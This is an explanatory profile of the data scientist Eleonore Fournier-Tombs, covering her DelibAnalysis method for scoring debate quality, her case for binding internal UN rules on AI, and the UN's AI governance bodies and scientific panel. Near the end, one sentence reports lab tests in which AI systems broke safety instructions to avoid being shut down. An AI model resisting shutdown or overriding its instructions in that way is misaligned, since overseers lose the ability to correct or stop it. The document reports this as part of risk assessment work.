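# Eleonore Fournier-Tombs on the UN's role in AI governance and on gender

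## Who is Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, and how did she measure the quality of political debate?

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs is a data scientist who spent much of her career in and around the United Nations and became New York State's chief AI officer in January 2026. At the UN, she worked on what rules should govern AI worldwide and the UN's own use of it. She has also written about AI and gender, notably in "Gender Reboot" (2023).

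Fournier-Tombs began her research with political argument, developing a method for her doctorate that sorts online comments by how well they contribute to a debate. The thesis came with data and test results, so readers can check how well the method worked, which is seldom possible with proposals for new UN institutions.

### Career

Fournier-Tombs studied at McGill University in Montreal, the School of Oriental and African Studies in London and the University of Toronto. Early in her career, she worked at the UN's Office of Information and Communications Technology on Rio+20, the 2012 conference on sustainable development. She won a UN21 Award, a prize for UN staff, for that work. The United Nations University, her later employer, gives two dates for the award. Her UNU-CPR staff profile, *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*, gives 2012, while a UNU-CPR news item gives 2021. Both name Ban Ki-moon as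 the Secretary-General who gave her the award, and he left office at the end of 2016, so 2012 is almost certainly right.

From 2012 to 2015 she managed data and online communications at the Human Development Report Office, the part of the UN Development Programme that publishes the Human Development Index. She then went to the University of Geneva for her doctorate, which she defended in June 2018, and to McGill for a postdoctoral fellowship. Between 2018 and 2020 she worked at the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of OCHA, the UN office that coordinates emergency relief. There she helped model COVID-19 in countries already in crisis, work she continued at the World Bank in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 she founded a research lab at the University of Ottawa's Faculty of Law, where she shared a Canadian grant for a project on AI and COVID-19 in Senegal and Mali.

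She then joined the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching organization. According to its Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), she led a program on AI and gender in Southeast Asia at the university's institute in Macau. UNU-CPR then hired her to run a new program as Head of Anticipatory Action and Innovation. In humanitarian work, "anticipatory action" means help that agencies release before a forecast crisis arrives, usually when a prediction passes an agreed threshold. Her program had the broader job of strengthening the center's foresight, and much of what it published in its first year dealt with the ethics and governance of AI.

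On January 12, 2026, StateScoop reported that New York State had named her its chief AI officer. She replaced Shreya Amin, whom the state had appointed less than a year earlier. The Carnegie Council profile *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*, which lists her events up to November 2026, still gives this as her post. She also teaches a course at NYU in data science for global affairs.

### The UN bodies in her work

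Several UN bodies and agreements with similar names recur in her writing, and they differ a good deal in what they can decide.

The United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), where she held this post, is a UN think tank that publishes research and advice. Any paper she wrote there is an argument addressed to the UN and is not binding.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Advisory Body), a group of 38 experts, in 2023 to advise on the international governance of AI. Fournier-Tombs was its research lead, not a member. UNU-CPR described her job as coordinating research support for the members as they prepared a draft report for December 2023 and a final one for 2024. The recommendations are therefore the members' own, even where they resemble her earlier writing.

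A separate body, the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism (the Effective Multilateralism Board), examined the broader subject of how international cooperation works as a whole. In its 2023 report, the board called for a global architecture for AI.

In 2024, governments in the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In August 2025, they passed a resolution creating the Scientific Panel on AI to assess AI's risks, opportunities and impacts every year.

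### How DelibAnalysis works

Political theorists use "deliberation" to mean discussion that meets demanding standards. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Processing to Enhance Deliberation in Political Online Discussions*, divide it into four dimensions: people exchange arguments, respond to one another, have equal opportunities to take part, and stay civil. Much of the theory goes back to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who described a "public sphere" in which citizens form opinions by reasoning together. Fournier-Tombs (2018), in *DelibAnalysis*, examined the quality of this sphere now that much of it has moved to Facebook pages and blogs. She studied conversations between citizens and their elected representatives in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. She wanted a method for large datasets, which take too long to read and grade by hand.

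She graded debate with the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), a coding scheme that the political scientist Marco Steenbergen and three colleagues published in 2003 for use on parliamentary debates. A trained coder checks that each speech contains a "demand" (a proposal about what to do), then scores the speech on several indicators. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) list seven in *From DQI to C-DQI*: participation, level of justification, content of justification, respect for the groups a policy would help, respect toward other people's demands, respect toward counterarguments, and constructive politics (a willingness to look for common ground). Each indicator has a short scale. For level of justification, a demand with no reason scores lowest, followed by one with a reason that isn't clearly linked to it, then one with the link spelled out. A demand with more than one complete justification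 scores highest.

As Fournier-Tombs describes it, DelibAnalysis combines two techniques, one that grades comments for quality and one that groups them by topic.

The grading is only partly automatic, because people must first score a sample of comments by hand on the DQI. Through supervised machine learning, a program then learns from this sample, using the human scores as the right answers.

The program then finds patterns in the coded sample and uses them to grade the unscored comments. Fournier-Tombs chose a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts comments through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether a comment is longer than forty words or contains the word "because". Each tree learns from a different random sample of the coded comments and chooses its splits from random subsets of the features. The trees then vote on how to classify each comment,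 and the forest assigns the class with the most votes. Single trees tend to fit chance patterns in their training data, and voting cancels out much of that error.

To identify topics, she used k-means clustering, which represents each comment as a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. She used the usual weight for each word, "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In its basic form, it multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the comment by log(N/n), where N is the number of comments and n is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in almost every comment gets a weight near zero, while a rare word gets a large weight. The algorithm then places k centers among the comments, assigns every comment to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its comments, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Comments that share distinctive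 words end up in the same cluster. This step needs no hand-coding, but somebody still has to choose k and decide what each cluster is about.

The hand-coding deserves closer scrutiny than the machine learning because it determines what the machine learns. A coder using the DQI gives each comment several scores. Shizgal and colleagues point out that the index has no standard way to combine these into one number, so anyone who wants one must invent a rule. The simplest is to add up the scores, but this lets high scores on one indicator offset low scores on another and gives the most weight to indicators with the widest scales. In their own version, Shizgal and colleagues rescaled every indicator to run from 1 to 4, then took the average. This stops indicators with wider scales from counting more, though a comment can still make up for having no argument by being polite.

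Any line between good and poor deliberation is also a choice. To label a whole debate "reasoned", someone would have to decide how often its speakers must offer a good justification, and there is no obvious answer. *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites* addresses this difficulty by comparing real settings, a parliament and a citizens' forum, on the same indicators and using the best cases as the benchmark. The grades from DelibAnalysis are likewise safest when used to rank one body of comments against another, and Fournier-Tombs did use them to study the differences between platforms.

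### Checking such a classifier

A random forest will grade any comment, so researchers test it by checking how often its grades match those of careful human coders. The share of correct labels can mislead when one class is much more common than the others. If 70 of 100 test comments are poor, 25 middling and 5 good, a program that always answers "poor" is right 70% of the time, and a classifier that scores 80% is only ten points better. A classifier could miss all five good comments, the ones that matter most to a theorist of deliberation, and still score 95%. Researchers therefore also report precision and recall for each class. Precision is the share of the comments the program put in a class that belonged there, and recall is the share of the comments belonging in a class that the program found.

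A classifier's mistakes can also distort a comparison between platforms if they affect one platform more than the other. People may write differently on Facebook and on blogs, and a classifier trained mostly on one can misjudge the other. A difference in grades might then reflect writing style rather than the quality of debate.

A classifier may also come to rely on the length of a comment, which has some basis because giving reasons takes space. *Automating the analysis of online deliberation*, a study of polarized discussions about climate change, found that longer comments did tend to score higher when human coders graded their argumentation. Automated toxicity scores likewise tracked the coders' grades for respect. The study concluded that such measures can supplement careful hand-coding but cannot replace it. A classifier that relies on word count will overrate long rants.

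### From Facebook to parliaments, and from forests to language models

During her fellowship at McGill, Fournier-Tombs applied the method to legislative debates, the kind of text for which Steenbergen and his colleagues had designed the DQI. In *Big data and democratic speech*, Fournier-Tombs and MacKenzie (2021) set out techniques for grading debates in the legislatures of Canada's three northern territories, Yukon, the Northwest Territories and Nunavut. Yukon has the usual Canadian party politics, while members in the other two territories sit without parties and govern by consensus, so one could ask whether parties make debate better or worse. The full project covers hundreds of thousands of speeches over the two decades since the creation of Nunavut, and the two researchers say they could not attempt it without a computer. They wrote the article to demonstrate the techniques so that others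 can use and improve them, and they suggest also applying them to court rulings, party platforms, campaign speeches and newspaper articles.

Others did take up the problem with newer tools. In *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 automated measures on 3,862 hand-coded comments about news videos on YouTube and Twitter. The measures ranged from simple word lists through trained classifiers to generative models such as GPT-4o. As the researchers expected, the newer methods did better overall, but how much better depended strongly on what they were measuring (interactivity, diversity, rationality or incivility). Performance also varied widely between models of the same type. A random forest is one of the older methods, so someone starting the Geneva thesis today would probably choose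 another tool, though they would still need hand-coded comments to check whether it worked on their own material.

Language models can apply a written codebook without hand-coded training examples, which removes one of the constraints Fournier-Tombs faced. It is less clear whether they apply it consistently. Shizgal and colleagues, who cite her work as an early attempt to automate the DQI, had six language models each score 100 committee transcripts from the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.40 across the whole DQI. It was only 0.08, barely better than chance, on level of justification, which is one of the main things the index is meant to measure.

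Part of the trouble may be that the DQI is meant for single speeches, whereas the models scored blocks of up to 1,500 words. A typical turn in these committees lasts ten words, so one block holds about fifty turns by many different speakers, and it is hard to assign the whole block a single level of justification. But block length cannot be the whole explanation. When the six models scored the same blocks using a codebook that a language model had written from the academic literature, they agreed well on respect and civility (0.79) but again poorly on justification (0.20), perhaps because it is easier to recognize rudeness than to judge whether a reason supports a conclusion.

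Agreement also rose, to an alpha of 0.57 or 0.58, when a model wrote the codebook from a sample of the transcripts. Those codebooks dropped justification and added criteria such as procedural decorum, which are easy to agree on. Higher agreement does not prove that a measure is better, since counting words would produce perfect agreement. Shizgal and colleagues checked the scores against another language model's ratings of short exchanges, which human annotators had partly validated. The old DQI did about as well as most of its rivals, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for the others. They also report a more encouraging result from a 2025 study of parliamentary debates, in which Mitchell Bosley showed language models a few worked examples and got them to apply the DQI with about as much agreement as human coders reach.

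Fournier-Tombs has since turned to AI agents that take part in political deliberation themselves. *An Ethical Grey Zone*, a Carnegie Council article from November 2024, urged researchers and policymakers to agree on ethical principles for this use. Early results suggest that such agents are poor substitutes for people. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports experiments in which language models deliberated with one another, and measures whether their preferences became more consistent with their stated considerations, as happens in good human forums. With detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the models gained 0.029 on the index, compared with 0.099 for people. They did best on a practical local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. On Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala, where the dispute is largely about values, they became less consistent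 after deliberating.

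## How should the UN regulate its own use of AI?

In 2021, Fournier-Tombs argued that the UN needed an "internal regulation" for AI, meaning binding rules for its own use of the technology. She made the case in the journal Big Data & Society and, for general readers, in *Why the United Nations urgently needs its own regulation for AI* (The Next Web, 2021). *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) addresses rules for states and companies instead.

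### The case for an internal regulation

Fournier-Tombs started from the rules for AI that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, which have since become the EU's AI Act. The draft placed the strictest duties on uses it classed as high-risk. The EU has no jurisdiction over the UN, which answers to international law, so a UN agency could use AI in these ways without following the rules. Fournier-Tombs wrote that this was already happening. The UN was using AI to identify people by their biometrics, assess who qualifies for public assistance and dispatch emergency services, all of which the draft classed as high-risk.

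The UN had ethical guidance. OCHA, where Fournier-Tombs had worked, had a Peer Review Framework for overseeing how teams develop and use AI models. She objected that such tools lack legal backing, which makes them "merely best practices with no means of enforcement".

Making the rules binding would solve only part of this problem. A company that breaks the EU's rules faces an outside regulator, while the UN would be enforcing an internal regulation against itself. The regulation's effect would therefore depend on who inside the UN could stop a project and whether that person answered to the agency that wanted it.

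### Biometrics, Palantir and the people who receive aid

Two of her main examples involve data about people who depend on aid. UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, had built a database of biometric records from 7.1 million refugees. The World Food Programme (WFP) also used biometrics to identify refugees when distributing aid, and in 2019 critics objected to its use of biometrics in Yemen. That year, WFP signed a US$45 million contract with Palantir, an American data analysis company. Amnesty International and other groups had raised human rights concerns about Palantir.

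Fournier-Tombs warns of surveillance of aid recipients and exclusion of the most vulnerable. Refugees can hardly refuse a fingerprint scan if their food depends on it, and an agency's database of refugees would also help a hostile government find them. Ordinary errors can exclude people. UNHCR interviews and registers about 100,000 refugees a month, and UNHCR (2025) describes AI models that check the registration data for irregularities, partly to catch people who misrepresent their circumstances. These checks have a good purpose, since false and duplicate records divert aid from people who need it. But if the models wrongly flagged just 1% of registrants, about 1,000 people would come under suspicion every month. People with lost papers or inconsistent records would probably be wrongly flagged more often than others.

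In a 2023 brief with Rebecca Brubaker and Eduardo Albrecht, Fournier-Tombs addressed the risk of AI-made disinformation in conflicts. UNHCR stressed in *AI can help protect forcibly displaced* (2026) that reliable information can be a matter of safety for refugees, especially when rumors affect where they go. An internal UN regulation could do little about this disinformation because it would not apply to outsiders who produce false material, but it could govern what the UN itself publishes. The UN now has an operating procedure on that subject, *The Use of AI Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026).

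### Approval before use

Fournier-Tombs most wanted to borrow the authorization process from the Commission's draft. She compared it to the approval of a new drug or car. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its developer must compile a detailed file describing the models and data and explaining how the developer will deal with accuracy, privacy and discrimination.

The comparison with drugs makes the draft sound stricter than it was. For most of the high-risk uses on the Commission's list, developers would assess their own systems, and outside bodies would assess mainly those for biometric identification. If the UN copied this arrangement, many of its teams would certify their own work. For something closer to drug approval, it would have to give some office the power to reject an agency's system.

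Fournier-Tombs expected a clear approval process to help developers as well. UN work is highly political and affects very vulnerable people, so managers are slow to trust a new tool, and each data scientist has to win them over separately. She believed this was why the UN seemed to develop many systems but abandon them before using them in real decisions. An approved team could point to its authorization instead of arguing its case from scratch.

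She also hoped that countries would copy the regulation, and compared this to the "Brussels Effect", in which EU rules spread abroad largely because companies that want to sell in Europe often find it simpler to follow the same rules everywhere. The UN has no market of that size, but it does buy from technology companies, as the Palantir contract shows, and it could require its suppliers to meet its standards. Governments would have less reason to adopt those standards, apart from the UN's example.

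### Did Jetson stall for want of certification?

We can test the claim about trust against Jetson, her example of an abandoned tool. UNHCR launched it in May 2017 to predict how many displaced people would arrive in each region of Somalia. UN Global Pulse, a UN data innovation lab that later helped to develop it, describes a dashboard of monthly predictions for 18 regions, based on past displacement, conflict, prices, wages and unusual weather. Goat prices turned out to be a useful signal. Petrova (2025) points out in *How well can machine learning tools for humanitarian forecasting be used* that goats need food and water and cannot stay on the move for long, so a family about to leave has a reason to sell them.

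In June 2021, Fournier-Tombs wrote that Jetson did not appear to have been updated since 2019. She thought UNHCR was unlikely to adopt the tool in its operations unless a new regulatory system could certify it, but she offered no evidence that the lack of certification had held it back.

Accuracy is a more obvious concern, particularly if forecasts are to guide anticipatory action. An agency and its donors agree in advance on the threshold for releasing money, the amount and a spending plan. If they set the threshold low, they will sometimes pay for a crisis that never comes, and if they set it high, they will miss some real crises. Petrova reports that AHEAD, a Danish Refugee Council model, led to the right decision 69% of the time when used as an alarm for increases of 1,200 displaced people in Burkina Faso. As with the comment classifiers, that figure is hard to judge without knowing how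 often such increases occur.

Jetson predicted the actual number of arrivals, which is harder. Petrova reports a root mean square error of between 6,288 and 7,361 people, when the average number of arrivals was only 3,255. Because this measure squares each error before averaging, a few large misses can raise it a lot. Arrivals in Somalia varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7,700 and a peak of 76,267, so large misses were easy to make.

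Guessing the average every time gives a root mean square error equal to the standard deviation. If the test months were typical, Jetson's error was therefore only 4% to 18% smaller than the error from guessing the average. A strict certifier might have refused to approve Jetson for deciding where to send supplies.

UNHCR had not presented it as ready for that. It calls Jetson an "experiment", and in a notice accompanying the code, it declined to vouch for any advice or analysis based on the predictions. But its archived website for *Project Jetson* gives the overall goal as expanding to more regions and publishing a package that partners could use. Plans for the tool continued after Fournier-Tombs wrote about it. According to Petrova, the Global Pulse researchers intended to build an interactive dashboard for humanitarian teams, an idea that dates from their 2022 paper on forecasting displacement.

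*Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people* (Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz, 2022) offers the best support for Fournier-Tombs's diagnosis. Drawing on their own experience of building models for Somalia, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz found no standard protocols for such work, and wrote that people had to choose between methods without knowing all the options. UN Global Pulse likewise had trouble comparing models without a common framework, and created "modelling cards" to help people discuss how each one works. If nobody can say what a good model looks like, a cautious manager will reasonably avoid using any. A certifying office would have had to write standards, which might have given managers a basis for choosing. But researchers can agree on standards without an office that licenses models, so the lack of standards is a weaker argument for compulsory authorization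 than it first appears.

Certification would not have supplied better data either. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz note that agencies seem to collect displacement figures mainly where there is a current emergency. By March 2021, Iraq had gone through 120 rounds of measurement, while the Philippines had gone through only five focused on natural disasters. In *Modelling gridded forced displacement across Africa* (2026), UNHCR still traced many of the field's limitations to the availability of data. War can also change faster than a model can learn. *Forecasting displacement and solutions for decision making in volatile contexts* (2025), a case study from Ukraine, reports that the usual forecasting models did not suit a full-scale war and that a much simpler tool worked better.

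UNHCR has continued forecasting displacement without the regulatory system Fournier-Tombs proposed. In 2025, it listed Jetson as part of its long history with predictive tools and described a new Global Early Warning System that would forecast the scale, timing and direction of displacement. UNHCR hopes these warnings will let it send help before people have to flee. The lack of certification may still have slowed the move from experiment to routine use. In July 2026, nine years after Jetson's launch, UNHCR was still describing its displacement forecasting in Somalia as a pilot.

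### What the UN has done since 2021

In 2022, the UN System Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN organizations, issued its Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence. Under these principles, UN organizations should do no harm, use AI only where it is necessary and proportionate to a defined purpose, protect privacy and keep people in control. The principles are the kind of ethical guidance Fournier-Tombs had found insufficient, and they include no procedure for authorizing an AI system. In 2023, she called on the UN to put the principles into practice.

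Later that year, senior UN managers set up a task force to develop a common framework for the whole system. The task force surveyed what agencies were doing, and the resulting *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, 2024) found that they had made progress separately and risked duplicating each other's work. Some had already written tools that others could use, such as criteria from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, for assessing the risks of commercial AI products.

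The Secretariat's data protection and privacy policy is the closest the UN has come to a binding rule on its own use of AI. Guterres set out the policy in a bulletin that took effect on March 13, 2024 (United Nations, 2024). The head of each Secretariat department must now carry out an impact assessment when the department uses AI to process personal data, or data that identify nobody but could put vulnerable people at risk. Forecasts like Jetson's might well count as the latter, since an armed group could use a map of where displaced people are heading. In the assessment, the department head must weigh benefits against possible harms, ask whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and consider not going ahead.

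The department head then decides what to do, and may consult the Secretariat's Chief Data Protection and Privacy Officer but doesn't have to. That officer can review a department's use of data without being asked, and the UN's internal auditors may check compliance from time to time. The bulletin is binding, but it doesn't include the authorization Fournier-Tombs wanted, because nobody outside the department has to approve the AI system itself before it goes into use.

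The bulletin also gives limited help to people who object. They can ask whether an automated decision affects them, or ask the Secretariat to delete their data, but they must show that the request is well founded. If the department head refuses, a committee can in most cases review the refusal and make a recommendation, and a senior UN official then makes the final decision. The bulletin covers the Secretariat, including OCHA, but it does not cover WFP. UNHCR has its own data protection policy.

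UNHCR's approach to AI, published in 2025, includes impact assessments at the planning stage of a project. An Architecture Review Board reviews AI systems for security, compatibility with other systems and capacity to grow, but not for possible harm to refugees. Staff must also complete a risk review, where they can record dangers from AI. The agency was still developing its full AI governance framework when it published the document. It did set one clear limit, which is that a tool meant to speed up decisions on refugee status will look for delays in the process but will not decide who qualifies.

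The UN's International Organization for Migration (IOM) has gone further toward authorization. In *Responsible & ethical AI use*, IOM describes a process that requires approval before design and deployment. Staff rate each proposed use from "Low" to "Very High" risk, and the rating determines who must sign off, up to IOM's executives. However, IOM approves its own systems and names no penalty for a team that skips approval.

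Any wider system would have many projects to examine. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) counted 729 AI projects across the UN, up from 406 a year earlier, and *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* (Smith, 2026) reported that agencies were expanding their use of AI while their budgets shrank. An office that examined every project as thoroughly as a drug regulator examines medicines would soon have a long queue. Sorting projects by risk, as IOM does, would shorten it, but somebody outside the team would need to check the rating, because a team could otherwise avoid the hardest questions by rating its own project "Low".

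## What should the UN do to govern AI worldwide?

An internal regulation would bind only the UN, but companies and governments build and use most of the world's AI. Fournier-Tombs considered rules for them in *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, a technical note that UNU-CPR published in September 2023. She wrote it with Muznah Siddiqui, also of UNU-CPR, and two law professors, Céline Castets-Renard and Valère Ndior. They drew on a workshop with more than 30 academics and UN figures, and built on the Effective Multilateralism Board's recommendation that governments agree on a timeline for a global architecture. They hoped to inform the choices of the members of the AI Advisory Body, which Guterres had just announced.

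### Why the UN?

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues argue that AI's harms cross borders, so no government can deal with them by regulating only at home. A propagandist in one country can use a model from a second country to mislead voters in a third.

On its own, this argument supports international cooperation but not UN leadership, since a smaller group such as the G7 could also write common rules. The case for the UN depends on its 193 member states and the work it already does. Regional organizations such as the African Union are developing their own approaches and might oppose a global scheme that ignored them. Without coordination, companies and charities could face conflicting standards. AI also threatens UN missions directly, for instance through disinformation, which was partly blamed for a deadly 2022 attack on the UN's peacekeeping operation in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

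The argument for a UN role based on its broad membership has good support. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI. A UN process would include the rest. It would also include governments with very different views of human rights, and the four co-authors expected some of them to object to linking AI standards to human rights treaties.

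### How the parts would fit together

The co-authors used three existing bodies as models: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel; the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science; and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors the use of nuclear technology. They broke these bodies down into 13 "building blocks" that governments could adapt for AI. They wrote that they "do not imply" that creating a new agency is the only way forward.

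The slowest-changing part would be a convention, a binding treaty that sets out principles and general obligations. The co-authors would base it on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a non-binding text from 2021. Because governments can take years to negotiate or amend a treaty, the convention would leave details to separate standards and protocols on subjects such as hardware, trade, labor and open-source technology. Working groups could revise those standards and protocols regularly.

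Scientists would supply the evidence. The IPCC takes about six years to produce a full assessment, which is far too slow for AI, so the co-authors suggested assessments every year or even more often. A technical commission would meet regularly, with subgroups for different topics, and send recommendations to a governing council. The equivalent councils at ICAO and the IAEA have 36 and 35 members. Above the council, an assembly of all member states would meet every one to three years to elect the council and vote on some larger decisions.

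Suppose an assessment found that AI had become much better at imitating people's voices. The technical commission could draft a standard for labeling artificial speech, and the council could approve it, without reopening the convention. Regional commissions would then help countries apply it.

Companies and civil society groups could apply to join a list of invited organizations. They would contribute to meetings but have no vote, because companies, unlike governments, do not answer to citizens. Natorski finds a similar arrangement in practice, with many kinds of organization taking part in international work on AI but states making the decisions. Companies would still have a good deal of influence without a vote. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of the most current evidence about advanced AI is proprietary,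 so a company could affect the outcome by choosing what to disclose.

### Four decisions for governments

The co-authors left four matters for policymakers to decide: agility, participation, coordination and scope.

Agility means keeping up with a technology that changes constantly. The co-authors argued that this doesn't require broad, voluntary rules, though many people think it does. They pointed out that "agile" comes from software development, where teams release code in short cycles. Regulators could likewise revise detailed standards often while the convention stayed binding.

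They also suggested that the UN might have to move beyond decisions by consensus, which let one government block the rest. Jimena Viveros, a member of the AI Advisory Body, described this problem at *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* (2025), a Carnegie Council event that Fournier-Tombs moderated. She said that talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons had gone on for almost a decade under a rule of unanimity, and somebody always objected. Under majority voting, though, a government that loses a vote can refuse to join the treaty. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so a convention without those two countries would not cover most of what it was meant to govern.

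Governments would have to choose how to involve companies and civil society. Besides the list of invited organizations, the co-authors proposed regular consultations and closer work with technical standards bodies.

UN governance of AI would need to be coordinated with regional and national rules, and with UN agencies that already work on AI in their own fields, such as the World Health Organization. The co-authors saw humanitarian relief as a possible model because one body coordinates agencies with defined roles.

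One question of scope is whether a new system should cover military AI. Some people want it to cover only civilian uses, because separate disarmament talks already cover autonomous weapons. The co-authors reported that many others think leaving out arms control would be a mistake. They raised the possibility of separate but overlapping bodies, but did not settle the question. They also did not decide which civilian uses should count as high-risk, though they noted an objection from feminist and other civil society groups that the same use can be much more dangerous for marginalized people than for the general population.

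### What the UN created

The AI Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. According to Natorski, the body found hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles for AI but no global framework that was both comprehensive and representative. Two of the report's seven recommendations, a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI governance, went into the Global Digital Compact that month.

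Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations over how the panel would work, and the General Assembly created it in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms independently of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. They review existing research instead of conducting their own, and their mandate forbids them to prescribe policy.

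The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Attendees included governments, technology companies, academics and civil society, according to *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Global Issues, 2026). The panel had released its first report a few days earlier, and at the launch Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

The UN has built the parts of the architecture that produce evidence and discussion, but it has no AI convention and no council to approve standards under one. At a Carnegie Council event in April 2026, Fournier-Tombs called the UN's frameworks "light-touch" and attributed this mainly to relations between countries and what they can currently agree on.

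### Four ways to assess AI risk

In September 2025, Fournier-Tombs advised the new panel in a Global Observatory article, *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. She wanted a method that the panel could repeat every year, since otherwise nobody could tell whether AI policies were reducing risk. Choosing what to measure is hard because there are so many candidates, with 1,600 AI risks listed in one MIT database.

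She looked at how the UN and other institutions monitor dangers such as famine and epidemics, and sorted their methods by who collects the data, who analyzes it and how much of the world each analysis covers. The names in the first column are shorthand for her numbered approaches.

| Method | Who collects the data | Who analyzes it | Scope | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global assessment | UN | UN | Global | IPCC climate reports |
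| UN country assessments | UN | UN | National | Food insecurity ratings |
| National self-reporting | National bodies | National bodies, then the UN | National and global | WHO monitoring of epidemic risks |
| Shared data | UN | National bodies | National and global | World Bank climate data portal |

Criminals can clone someone's voice and phone the family for money (this example is not from her article). For a global assessment of this fraud, UN experts would pool studies and police figures from around the world and report whether losses were rising. They might miss a surge in one country where people often send money by phone.

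UN country assessments would measure such differences, perhaps rating the danger at 4 out of 5 in one country and 2 in its neighbor. The UN could offer help to any country rated above an agreed level, much as food insecurity ratings can trigger aid. But it would need reliable data on every country, which takes a lot of money and coordination.

National self-reporting would shift most of the work to governments. Their police know the local scams, but one force might count every complaint and another only convictions. Some governments would also report late or not at all. If the UN chose shared data instead, it would publish figures from banks, police and charities and leave each government to judge its own risk. Countries with few analysts would probably benefit least.

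The panel can combine the four methods. Fournier-Tombs suggested that if it wanted a report ready for a Global Dialogue in 2026, it should begin with a global assessment and add country assessments and self-reporting over time. An outside observatory, such as UNESCO's or the OECD's, could do the country assessments. She also stressed "backward compatibility", meaning that the panel should choose measures that later reports could repeat.

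The panel did begin globally. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) organizes its findings by seven themes, such as economic effects and human rights, rather than by country. Some of its figures could serve as a baseline, such as the United States' 75% share and China's 15% share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. But these figures measure who controls AI, not how much harm it does, and the executive summary doesn't rate any risk on a scale. That will make it hard to tell in a year whether a danger such as voice fraud has grown.

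The panel also found that existing governance measures are rarely tested to see how well they work in practice, which is what Fournier-Tombs hoped yearly comparisons would show. The panel could add such comparisons to its next annual report, which will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

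Salvaggio (2026) makes a different complaint in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objecting that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. He approves of one passage, which attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, but thinks much of the rest undermines it. If the panel or an observatory recorded which company made a system and who deployed it, readers could see whose decisions led to the harm.

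### Present harms and catastrophic risk

In the 2023 note, Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors wrote that AI's risks range from benign to catastrophic, but they focused on bias, surveillance, autonomous weapons and disinformation. They cited a paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues on evaluating AI models for extreme risks, but mainly to introduce the problem of unintended bias. In a footnote, they quoted the Effective Multilateralism Board's suggestion of a fund for research on existential risks, but they did not develop the idea.

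At the November 2025 event, Fournier-Tombs discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI). Following a paper led by Dan Hendrycks, she defined it as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Her "greatest concern" for international cooperation was that AGI could enter global decision-making and shape the world's goals without diplomats understanding what was happening.

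She thinks a milder form of this has already begun. At the April 2026 event, she described students handing in assignments with the same arguments, examples and recommendations because they had used the same kind of tool. If diplomats draft their speeches this way, countries may end up with the same positions, and their representatives may stop thinking hard about them. Countries would gradually lose political independence, which is neither on the usual list of present harms nor a sudden catastrophe.

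She did not rank present harms against catastrophic risk at either event. She also discussed future risks in a podcast in early 2026, and the UNU-CPR summary of the episode contains no such ranking.

There may be a good political reason not to rank the dangers. Pouget and colleagues warn that a UN process focused on advanced AI would frustrate the many countries that worry more about missing its benefits. But a panel with limited time must still decide how much time to give each danger, and most of the methods in Fournier-Tombs's article suit harms that happen often. The UN can count hungry people or fraud victims every year, but for catastrophes that have never happened it would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what models can do and whether their safeguards hold. Nuclear safety is a partial precedent, since a country can assess its reactors without waiting for an accident.

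The UN scientific panel's preliminary report describes AI-generated sexual abuse material that is already circulating, and laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

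### Does little adoption mean little risk?

Explaining why countries differ in their exposure, Fournier-Tombs remarked in passing in her 2025 article that "if there is not much AI adoption, there is not much AI risk". She is right about some harms, since an algorithm can't wrongly deny someone benefits if the welfare office doesn't use one.

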